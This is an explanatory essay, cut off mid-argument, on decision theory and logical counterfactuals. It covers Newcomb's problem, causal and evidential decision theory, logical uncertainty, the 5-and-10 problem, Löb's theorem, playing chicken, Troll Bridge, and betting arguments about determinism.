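# Decision theory and the mathematical facts an agent could infer but cannot affect

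## What is the problem with facts an agent could work out but cannot change?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose among its options. In most versions, the agent imagines taking each option, works out what would happen, and picks the one with the best result. As it compares options, it holds some facts fixed, meaning it keeps them the same in every imagined case, and lets others vary. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella holds the weather fixed but lets it vary whether her coat gets wet. That case is simple, but problems arise with facts that no choice affects and that the agent could derive from what it already knows, given enough computing time. Mathematical facts are the clearest examples.

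Suppose you can take a large box, in which you can see a million dollars, or take both it and a small box holding a thousand. A reliable predictor put the million in the large box if and only if exactly one of two things was true: you would leave the small box behind, or a certain remote digit of pi is zero. Since you can see the million, you can conclude that the digit is not zero if you take only the large box, and that it is zero if you take both. Your choice cannot change the digit. But to compare the options, you have to imagine the one you will not take, and you cannot hold both the digit and the money fixed when you do. Say the digit is in fact not zero. If you hold it fixed and imagine taking both boxes, you have to imagine the large one empty. If you instead hold fixed the money in front of you, you have to imagine a different digit, and you appear to gain the extra thousand without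 losing the million. The case comes from Drescher's forum post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), where the discussion soon reached the general question of which facts to "hold fixed" and which to "let vary".

An agent can easily make the mistake of holding fixed something that depends on what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. Wolfgang Schwarz assigns utilities to a similar case in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter. Passing is worth 5 without study and 1 with it; failing is worth −2 without study and −8 with it. If the result is held fixed, not studying is better either way. But the result depends on whether the student studies, and she is 90 per cent confident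 of passing if she does and only 20 per cent if she does not. Weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability gives an expected utility of 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

Everyone agrees about the student. Agreement ends where a fact goes along with the choice without being an effect of it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Nothing will now change the contents.

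| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an option is as good as the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had chosen it. The expected utility of an act *A* is the sum, over the possible states *S* of the world, of P(*S* | *A*) × U(*A* and *S*), where P(*S* | *A*) is the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act. Schwarz calculates this for an agent who is 95 per cent confident that the prediction matches her choice, whichever she makes. One-boxing has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing has an expected utility of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected utility whenever the agent's confidence in the prediction exceeds 50.05 per cent.

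According to causal decision theory (CDT), an option is as good as the expected effects of choosing it. Robert Stalnaker suggested the change in the formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. They replaced the conditional probability with the probability of the counterfactual "if the agent were to do *A*, then *S* would obtain". Her act cannot affect a box filled earlier, so this probability, *p*, is the same whether she takes one box or two. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is.

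Two-boxers often add to the story a friend who helped fill the boxes and wants the agent to do well. The friend will hope that she takes both boxes, whether the opaque box is empty or full. Two-boxers see no reason for her to ignore this advice, since she can be sure of it without hearing it. One-boxers reply that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took two left with a thousand. In Schwarz's version of the two-boxers' response, there are two buttons marked "dark" and "blonde", and pressing the one that matches your hair pays a million if your hair is blonde and a thousand if it is dark. People who press "blonde" do much better, but a dark-haired person who presses "dark" has not made a mistake. Likewise, on this view, the two-boxer never had a million on offer. Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, answers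 a related complaint, that the predictor is like an examiner who gives marks only for wrong answers. Drescher replies that the agent, unlike the examinee, knows how the marking works and can take it into account.

Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without agreeing, because each argument assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether to hold the contents of the box fixed. The friend's advice is decisive if the agent should hold them fixed, and the winners' record is decisive if not.

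### Surgery on a graph

Causal decision theorists have a precise way to hold things fixed, using the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A rule at each node determines its value, or the probabilities of its possible values, from the nodes that point to it.

In a hypothetical three-node causal graph, a gene gives people a taste for cigarettes and separately gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Arrows run from the gene to smoking and from the gene to cancer, but no arrow joins smoking and cancer. Anyone who sees a stranger light a cigarette should raise her estimate that the stranger has the gene, and therefore her estimate that the stranger has cancer. To model making someone smoke, we delete the arrow into the smoking node, set the node to "smokes", and recompute only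 what lies downstream. This operation is called surgery. Nothing lies downstream of smoking, so the probabilities of the gene and of cancer don't change. Pearl writes P(cancer | smokes) for the probability after seeing someone smoke, and P(cancer | do(smokes)) for the probability after making someone smoke. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) illustrates the difference with a pavement. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, but pouring water on the pavement doesn't make it rain.

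Conditioning and surgery can lead to opposite decisions. Schwarz supposes that smoking has a value of 1 for the agent and cancer a value of −10, and that her probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. Conditioning, as in EDT, gives −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so she should abstain, even though abstaining would not protect her from cancer. Surgery uses the same probability of cancer for both options. If she thinks she is equally likely to smoke or abstain, that probability is 0.5, which gives −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining, so she should smoke. Most people find this causal answer the sensible one. Defenders of EDT can often reach it too, by arguing that the agent already feels the craving, so giving in to it is no further evidence about her genes.

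Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the gene case. In Yudkowsky's graph, the agent's state of mind at seven in the morning causes both the prediction, which determines the contents of the box, and the act at eight. If the act is separated from its causes, the contents of the box stay the same, so the agent takes both boxes. Gibbard and Harper accepted the analogy and held that anyone who smokes in the gene case should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

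Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the likeness hides an error. In the forum post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky observes that the agent should not believe the probability produced by surgery. In the gene case, surgery gives a smoker a 0.5 chance of cancer, when the actual chance is 0.8. The wrong number does no harm there because it still ranks the options sensibly, but in Newcomb's problem it costs the agent a million dollars. A causal decision theorist can reply that the number is only for comparing options, not for forecasting. That seems fair up to a point, but it doesn't explain why this is the right way to compare them.

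Pearl's method also does not determine where to cut the causal graph. *Decision theory*, a 2009 forum post on his approach, compares an agent who sets her physical act with one who sets her own inner make-up. The predictor scanned that make-up, so the contents of the box causally depend on what the second agent sets, and she one-boxes. The method is exact once someone has drawn the graph and chosen the node, but much of the dispute is about those two steps.

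### When both boxes are transparent

In the opaque version, the agent doesn't know what is in the large box. In the version in Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates the agent seeing a million dollars in the large box. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the predictor puts a million dollars in the real one. If the simulated agent takes both, the predictor leaves it empty.

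Only the agent's response to a full box matters to this rule. Someone disposed to one-box on seeing the million will see it and collect it, whatever she would have done with an empty box. If the simulation is accurate, someone disposed to two-box on seeing the million will find the box empty. She then gets a thousand dollars if she takes both boxes and nothing if she takes only the empty one. Taking only the empty box would not contradict the prediction, which was about what she would do if she saw the million.

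Suppose the agent now looks and sees the million. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that CDT and EDT then both recommend taking both boxes. CDT already recommended this. EDT changes its recommendation because the correlation that favoured one-boxing has gone: an agent who can see the money is certain of it whichever act she supposes herself to perform. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold beforehand, since she expects that looking would lose her a fortune.

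Drescher holds that she should still leave the thousand behind. Drescher argues that she would take only the large box if and only if the earlier state of the world, which the predictor examined, would lead her to do so. The predictor would have filled the large box if and only if that earlier state would lead her to take only that box. So if she were to take both boxes, the large one would not contain a million, even though it does and nothing can change that. Drescher concedes that this is far too counter-intuitive for a short talk to make convincing, but adds that people who accept it do better than people who reject it, who never see the million.

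Schwarz, criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts the figures but rejects the conclusion. He agrees that nearly all one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand, but argues that the rational choice is still to take both boxes, because doing so guarantees a thousand dollars more than taking one. Drescher and Schwarz disagree about whether an agent can let a fact it plainly sees vary when it imagines choosing otherwise. Drescher lets the million vary, even though it is as settled as any fact could be. The pi version at the start of this section adds a second settled fact, and the agent cannot hold both facts fixed and still imagine choosing otherwise.

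### Causal, evidential and logical dependence

The word "depends" can refer to several relations, and it helps to separate them. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. What the scribe writes depends causally on the display, because changing the display would change what is written, while writing something else would not affect the calculator.

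Evidential dependence is a relation between beliefs, and it holds in both directions. In Schwarz's definition, two propositions are independent for an agent if learning one doesn't change her probability for the other, and dependent otherwise. If earthquakes set off burglar alarms, an earthquake and an alarm are each evidence of the other, though only the earthquake causes the alarm.

Logical dependence is harder to define. Put two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe and have both add 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other. Yet if one shows 7,336 so will the other, barring a fault, and this is no coincidence of the kind that makes a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both pink. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two such machines "subjunctively depend" on the function they both compute. They doubt that a shared causal history is what matters, since humans and aliens who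 had never met could each have invented arithmetic, and their calculators would still agree. (In their terminology causal dependence is a special case of the subjunctive kind, so the scribe's page depends on the calculator in both senses.)

The textbook definition of logical independence is too coarse for this purpose. Two propositions are independent under this definition if all four combinations of their truth and falsity are possible. But a true statement of arithmetic could not have been false, so two of the four combinations are always impossible. The statement is therefore not independent of any proposition, even an unrelated one such as "someone had toast for breakfast."

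Deciding to smoke neither causes nor prevents the gene, but the decision may be evidence of it. Newcomb's prediction is also causally independent of the agent's choice, and the choice is again evidence of it. But the predictor modelled the agent's reasoning, and so in effect did the same computation as the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the predictor from the gene on this basis, and recommend both smoking and one-boxing. Nobody thinks the digit of pi depends causally on the choice of box, but when the agent can see the million, the choice is excellent evidence about the digit. It is much less clear whether the digit depends on the choice in any further sense, because "logically connected with" can easily come to mean no more than "inferable from".

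### Two calculators and an unknown product

The agent in the pi case must also be unsure of a number that follows from the definition of pi. An example of Yudkowsky's, first sketched in the forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, shows how her uncertainty differs from uncertainty about a coin toss.

Suppose someone writes a letter, copies it, and sends one copy to Mars and the other to Venus in sealed envelopes. Someone who has not read the letter can learn what is in the Venus envelope by opening the Mars one, because the two have a common cause. Someone who read the letter before it was copied learns nothing from either envelope. This illustrates a general rule for causal graphs. If you know all the common causes of two events, and know nothing about their joint effects, learning about one gives you no more information about the other. Statisticians say that the common causes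 screen the events off from each other.

Suppose you instead send one calculator to Mars and another to Venus, both about to compute 123 × 456. Before they leave, you inspect them down to the last transistor, but you do not do the multiplication yourself. You now know everything about their physical causes, so by the rule, your remaining uncertainty about the two displays should be uncorrelated. But it is correlated, because if you see 56,088 on the Mars display, you will immediately expect 56,088 on Venus, before any light could have passed between them.

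Yudkowsky's later version, in which calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune both compute 678 × 987, shows that insisting on the rule would lead you to misjudge bets. You know that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you find the two equally likely. If you treated the displays as independent, you would give a probability of one quarter to Mongolia showing the first number while Neptune shows the second. You would then value a ticket that pays $100 in that event at $25, although it is worth nothing because two working calculators will not disagree. You would also refuse to pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if *either* Mongolia shows the first number *or* Neptune shows the second, even though that ticket is certain to pay.

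Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node to the graph for the unknown result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. Seeing one display then gives you evidence about the result, and therefore about the other display. The node also handles unreliable calculators. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, most people would conclude that the true product is 56,088 and that the third calculator malfunctioned, which is how one reasons about a hidden cause from imperfect evidence. Yudkowsky claims only that our uncertainty about products behaves like uncertainty about a cause, not that products physically act on calculators.

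This state of mind is called logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. An agent could know exactly which universe she lives in, including all its laws and its initial conditions, and still be unsure of most of what follows from them.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow an agent to be uncertain about a mathematical fact she could work out, even if she has not yet done so. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. The axioms of probability require that if one statement implies another, the second be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. This follows from the rest of mathematics, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and an agent who obeys the axioms must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument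 applies to the negation, and she must give probability zero to the statement that it is a 7.

In a remark that Hacking made the starting point of a 1967 paper, the statistician Leonard Savage noted that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than they could win. People do not behave like that, and it is hard to see why they should. Before doing any computation, a sensible person gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth. Garrabrant and colleagues have since built an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that eventually assigns probabilities in this way.

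Allowing an agent to give the digit a probability of one tenth matters a good deal for decision theory. An agent who satisfied the usual axioms would be certain of the digit before she reached the boxes. She could learn nothing about pi from the million or from her own choice, and she would never have to ask whether to hold the digit fixed. If she can be unsure of the digit, as any real agent is, her choice can be evidence about it. An agent who weighs her options by what she can infer from them will then treat a digit of pi much as she treats the contents of Newcomb's box.

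## Why can an agent not simply use everything it can infer?

An agent cannot simply use everything it can infer, because some of what it knows about itself makes it incoherent to suppose that it takes a given option. An agent that held nothing fixed would need such suppositions. For each option, it would suppose that it takes the option, add this to everything else it knows, and derive what follows. It would then pick the option with the best consequences. No fact would need special treatment, and whether a digit of pi varied between options would depend on what the agent could derive. The incoherence arises even when the problem contains no predictor or hidden gene and the agent has nothing to be unsure about.

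### Supposing the worse option

Yudkowsky opens *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* with an example of Drescher's. An agent has a list of actions in which A6 is worth 6, A7 is worth 7, and so on. The agent knows that it always picks an action of the highest value. It first considers A7 and correctly values it at 7. Then it considers A6 and reasons: "Suppose I choose A6. I maximise value, and I already know of an action worth 7. So A6 must be worth at least 7." The reasoning is sound, but A6 is worth 6, so the agent has derived a contradiction. From a contradiction it can derive anything, including that A6 is worth a million.

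The same inference would be sensible in other circumstances. Yudkowsky imagines that the agent briefly loses its memory after choosing, and a trustworthy source then tells it that it chose A6. The agent should conclude that it had found A6 the better action. Yudkowsky compares this to learning that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, which would lead you to conclude that someone else did. But you probably don't think that someone else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald had not. An agent comparing its options needs the second kind of "if", but free inference supplies the first.

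### The five and the ten

In the formal version of the problem, the agent acts on the bad inference and thereby makes it true. No contradiction arises, so even a careful agent cannot reject the inference by noticing one.

In the version in *Embedded Agency*, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The universe is a short program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent is also a program, and it can read the code of both. It spends some time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though it seems that no such proof should exist.

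Part of the reason is the meaning of "if" in formal logic, where "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Any conditional with a false "if" clause is therefore true. If an agent takes the 5, it is true that if it takes the 10 it gets nothing, and also true that if it takes the 10 it gets a million. A proof that an action leads to some outcome is *spurious* when it depends on the fact that the agent will not take that action.

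The rest of the explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", for any statement P, can also prove P itself. Surprisingly, this means that a system can prove that its own proofs are reliable only for statements it can prove anyway.

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0".

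1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
4. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The agent has its own source code and can prove this much for itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

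The agent goes wrong by treating a formal conditional as the answer to what it would get if it took the 10. It has made no logical error, and everything it proved is true. More thought wouldn't help, because the extra searching is what leads it to the proof.

Benja Fallenstein first raised the worry, and the programmer Vladimir Slepnev gave a concrete example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). A separate program gives the agent a proof that a certain action is best, and the agent checks the proof and acts on it if it is valid. Slepnev shows how to write the program so that the proof is valid but the agent gets 5 instead of 10, so checking proofs for validity is not enough to protect the agent.

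Demski and Garrabrant admit that the agent in *Embedded Agency* is somewhat rigged, because it takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. A more even-handed agent would search for proofs about what each action yields, shortest first, and take the better action. That agent takes the 10, because it can very easily prove that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10. But it succeeds only because the universe is so simple. Slepnev adds a long calculation to the part of the universe program that runs when the agent takes the better option. The natural proof must now include the calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay about as short as before. An agent that prefers short proofs may then find the spurious one first.

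Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, attributes the failure to the agent's knowledge of the order in which it would find proofs. To get from "a proof exists" to "I will act on it", the agent must know something about this order, for instance that it would find a proof that the 10 pays 0 before any proof that the 10 pays something else.

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) gives another diagnosis, which is that a maximiser needs conditionals about the actions it rejects as well as the one it takes. An agent that settles for any action it can prove to yield at least 7 needs a conditional only about the action it goes on to take, so the "if" clause is true and the conditional is informative. Giving up maximising only partly solves the problem, though. An agent that keeps a default option unless it can prove that another is better still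 has to evaluate the default while considering leaving it. If the default is the 10, the agent can again prove that the 10 yields almost nothing and switch to the 5.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov devised the best-known safeguard, and Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) proves that it works. Slepnev's agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given statement has a proof in some formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. The agent first checks, for each action, whether the system proves that the agent will not take it. If there is such a proof for any action, the agent takes that action at once. Otherwise it looks for a proof of what each action would yield and takes the one with the highest yield. The first step is called "playing chicken with the universe" because the agent threatens to make the system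 wrong if the system proves that the agent will not take some action.

If the system proves only truths, the agent never has to carry out the threat, because a proof that it will not take the 10 would lead it to take the 10, and the system would have proved a falsehood. The same reasoning rules out spurious proofs. If the system proved that taking the 10 pays 0, it could combine this with the easy proof that taking the 10 pays 10 and conclude that the agent does not take the 10. The agent would then take it, so the system would again have proved a falsehood. The argument from Löb's theorem now fails at the second step, because a proof of P would lead the agent to take the 10 and make P false.

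Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, written as a program that runs the agent twice, once to fill the boxes and once to open them. The system proves that one-boxing yields a million and two-boxing a thousand. Suppose it also proved that one-boxing yields 42. The two payoffs for one-boxing would together imply that the agent does not one-box, and the safeguard would then make the agent one-box. So the system proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent gets the million. The agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic universe, so it could only ever have done one thing, but the safeguard prevents the formal system from proving which.

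Benson-Tilsen found that agents of this type have to play chicken in some form. His agents take each action in turn, go through its possible payoffs in some order, and record the first one that the system proves. An agent that tries 5 first for the five-dollar bill and 0 first for the ten-dollar bill takes the five-dollar bill. To be sure of the best action whatever the payoffs turn out to be, an agent must start from the highest possible payoff for every action. This is a form of chicken because, if the system could prove that the agent would not take some action, the agent would assign that action the highest payoff and take it.

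Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent with this safeguard deliberately sabotages its own self-knowledge, and that it might well delete the safeguard if it could rewrite its code. The safeguard also protects only an agent that is reasoning about itself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) apply the same method from outside to a program that always outputs "Low", where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. The system easily proves that the program will not output "Medium", so it also proves that outputting "Medium" is worth 3, and the method may name Medium as the program's best option. The program lacks the safeguard, so nothing blocks the spurious proof. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it even makes sense to ask what such a program should have done, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

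A stranger failure affects agents that do play chicken. In Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely, 0 if it stays where it is, and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge. The troll does this if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. The agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove. It plays chicken by crossing if it ever assigns crossing a probability of zero, which the troll counts as a dumb reason. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the higher expected utility.

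Suppose the agent could prove that crossing costs it 10, and it crossed anyway. Crossing looked worse than staying, so the agent must have been playing chicken, and the troll blows up the bridge. By reasoning this way, the agent shows that if there is a proof that crossing costs 10, then crossing does cost 10. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing costs 10, so it does not cross. Demski notes that the agent would still refuse if the explosion cost it only 0.000001.

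One commenter thought this perfectly sane, since an agent that can prove its own reasoning sound must have unsound reasoning. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before deciding whether it would be mad to play it. If she starts by assuming that she would have to be mad to play it, she may avoid the move only because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because she avoids it. I find the comparison persuasive within limits.

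### Options the agent never tries

These agents mostly rely on proofs, while real agents mostly rely on experience and probabilities, but using probabilities does not remove the problem. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it will not take the action, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

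A little doubt about what it will do lets the agent perform the division, but doesn't make the answer useful. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent infers that if it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning and much else is about to go wrong, so it goes left. If that is why it always goes left, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path. People sometimes think this way too. Someone about to take $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but the thought does her no harm because she is right to reject the $5.

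In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) gives the agent a logical inductor instead of a prover. A logical inductor works like a betting market, in which simple programs called traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Garrabrant supposes that one trader starts with most of the money. It bets accurately on what happens if the agent takes the 5, and bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the 10. The other traders have too little money to move the prices, so the agent takes the 5. The bets about the 10 are then void, because they were conditional on the agent taking it, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The agent never corrects its mistake because it never sees what the 10 would have paid.

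The rich trader is a worst case, and commenters pointed out that this example can be fixed. If the inductor gives probability 1 to whatever the agent has already proved, the easy proof that the 10 pays 10 makes the inductor certain of that payoff. But the example represents harder problems, where the agent has no such proof and must generalise from what it has seen.

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try each action at random now and then. Garrabrant's agent then learns to take the 10 nearly all the time. But random trials can be disastrous when some actions are very bad, and they show only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Garrabrant illustrates the second problem by adding a large reward for being *predicted* to take the 5 and giving the predictor the same beliefs as the agent. Neither can foresee a random trial, so the prediction is the same whichever bill the agent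 tries. The 10 therefore pays more in every trial, and the agent settles on it and misses the large reward. Demski regards random trials as related to playing chicken, and the troll can punish them too. A logical inductor might cross the bridge safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof from Löb's theorem and stops crossing.

### Cutting the choice off, or simulating it

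Yudkowsky's answer to the A6 problem is surgery, but on the agent's computation instead of its physical act. In timeless decision theory (TDT), one chooses as if setting the output of the computation one is running, wherever it is run. The agent picks the action *A* that maximises the sum, over outcomes *O*, of

U(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe),

where "□→" stands for the counterfactual "if it were that …, it would be that …". Inside the formula, the agent cuts the output off from everything that logically determines it, including the values of the actions and the fact that it picks the best. When it supposes A6, it has no route back to the conclusion that A6 beat A7. It still recalculates whatever depends on the output, such as a prediction made by running the same computation.

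This assumes that the agent has a graph showing which facts determine its output and which depend on it. Yudkowsky concedes that inventing the graph is "still magic". Soares and Fallenstein add that the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm when it is written in another programming language, and to know how its output bears on an opponent who copies it only 80 per cent of the time.

Wei Dai, who began the family of theories called updateless decision theory (UDT), doubted that the agent needed a graph. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Dai proposed that the agent take the program describing the world, replace itself in that program with the instruction "return A6", and compute the resulting utility, which is 6. The troublesome inference never arises because the agent "is simply not programmed to think that". While making the prediction, the agent may even assume that A6 has the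 higher utility, since a similar agent elsewhere would presumably choose A6 too. It drops this assumption after finishing the prediction and before assigning a utility to the result.

Substitution requires a description of the world with a clearly marked gap where the agent belongs. Yudkowsky objects that a real agent has no such description. For example, the agent's computer exerts a gravitational pull on its surroundings, and that pull depends on transistor states the agent has not yet calculated. Benson-Tilsen agrees that substitution would give the options their correct values in his simple universe, but he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning, and substitution alone does not enable them to do this.

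Either method would get an agent across the troll's bridge, if it could be made to work. Demski notes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that any theory with its own notion of counterfactuals passes this test easily, because the agent doesn't judge crossing by what it could infer from learning that it had crossed. Demski wants an agent that passes while giving full weight to everything it proves, which is harder.

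Yudkowsky and Dai agree that an agent considering A6 must ignore a true and easily inferred fact, that it will choose A7 because A7 is better. Drescher accepted that TDT avoids the mistake, and said he meant the example only to show that an agent has to specify what it holds fixed, and that different specifications give different kinds of "if". The example does very little to settle which specification to use, because an agent that ignores its own habit of maximising could still hold fixed the contents of a box, the state of the world a century ago or a digit of pi, or let any of them vary with its choice.

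## Must the laws of nature and the past be held fixed when they determine the choice?

Determinism is the view that the laws of nature, together with the complete state of the world at any one time, settle everything that happens at every other time. An agent who believes this faces a difficulty much like Drescher's. She can change neither the laws nor the state of the world in 1900, so it seems that she should hold both fixed when she compares her options. But together they entail what she will do, so if she holds both fixed, she can consistently imagine only one option. In the blog post *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Schwarz says that the facts outside our causal control are not closed under logical consequence. The agent controls neither the laws nor the past, but together they entail her choice, which she does control.

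The rule that leads causal decision theorists into this difficulty is easy to state. Let P(S) be the agent's probability for a statement S, and let P_A(S) be the probability she gives S when she supposes, in order to compare her options, that she does A. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, gives the rule as follows:

If the agent is certain that S is causally independent of A, then P_A(S) = P(S).

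This rule leads CDT to two-box in Newcomb's problem. EDT violates the rule there because it uses the conditional probability P(S | A) as P_A(S).

### A bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised two betting problems that use this rule to argue against CDT. *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives a version of the first, in which Billy has written a proposition P on a slip of paper and offers Suzie a choice between two bets on it.

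| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, was such that, given the actual laws of nature, she now lowers her hand. Suzie believes in determinism, so she knows that P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1. She is therefore sure to win a dollar with Bet 2 and lose a dollar with Bet 1.

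CDT nevertheless recommends Bet 1. P is about a time long before Suzie existed, so she cannot influence it, and under CDT she must give it the same probability, *p*, whichever bet she supposes she takes. Bet 1 is then worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1, and Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10. Bet 1 is $9 better whatever *p* is, just as two-boxing is $1,000 better in Newcomb's problem.

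David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which many causal decision theorists use, clarifies what Suzie is imagining. Suppose that she will in fact lower her hand. On Lewis's account, the nearest possible world in which she raises it has the same history as ours until a moment beforehand. Then a small "miracle" breaks our laws (perhaps a neuron fires that did not fire in our world), her hand goes up, and everything runs lawfully from then on. P is still true in that world, because it concerns only the state of the world in 10 million BC and what follows from that state under *our* laws. So Suzie would win $10 if she raised her hand. But she is certain that no miracle will occur, and therefore that she will not collect the $10.

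Ahmed concludes that CDT is false. Schwarz has the opposite intuition about this bet, and in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* he denies that it seriously challenges CDT. His position has some merit. Anyone who would take both boxes from a predictor she knew to be infallible has already accepted a sure thousand instead of a sure million because she could not affect whether the million was there, so losing a dollar to Billy should not trouble her much.

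### A bet on the laws

Schwarz finds the second bet much more serious. In it, an agent has strong evidence for a deterministic theory, D. Someone asks her whether D is true, and she cares only about giving a true answer. Surely she should say yes.

On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, CDT never prefers affirming D to denying it. Suppose that D is true and the agent is going to affirm it. If she had denied it instead, there would have been a miracle, so D would have been false and her denial true. If she is instead going to deny D, then had she affirmed it, there would also have been a miracle, so D and her affirmation would have been false. The two answers therefore do equally well if D is true, and denying D is better if it is false. Kment proves in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that denial is never worse, however confident the agent is of D.

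A causalist can avoid miracles by adopting Cian Dorr's view. He argues that if you had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have differed slightly, all the way back to the beginning of the universe. With these counterfactuals, CDT recommends affirming D and also recommends that Suzie take Bet 2. But Kment changes the proposition on Billy's slip so that the laws and the past swap roles. It now says that the laws of nature, whatever they are, would lead from the state the world was *actually* in yesterday to Suzie's lowering her hand. Dorr's counterfactuals hold the truth of this proposition fixed, so CDT again recommends the bet that she is certain to lose.

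### Elga's impossibility argument

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) shows that no way of supposing an act can give sensible answers to all these bets and also recommend two-boxing. The result covers every theory that values an option A by the expected value of its outcomes under P_A, provided that P_A obeys the laws of probability and gives A a probability of 1. That includes EDT and the best-known versions of CDT.

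The argument uses two problems in which the agent has the same options and the same beliefs. She can raise her hand or keep it down, and she thinks the deterministic theory D is more likely true than false. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand. In the first problem, she affirms D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping it down, and she cares only about being right. In the second, she gets a large prize *M* if H is true, whatever she does, and a small prize *T* if she keeps her hand down. The second problem is a Newcomb problem in which H corresponds to the million being in the opaque box and keeping her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes.

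Elga's three premises are as follows.

- *Bet*: in the first problem, the agent should raise her hand.
- *Two-box*: in the second problem, she should keep it down.
- *Suppositional*: some theory of the kind just described gives both of these answers.

Elga derives a contradiction through a short chain of inequalities. P_up stands for the agent's probabilities supposing she raises her hand, and P_down for her probabilities supposing she keeps it down.

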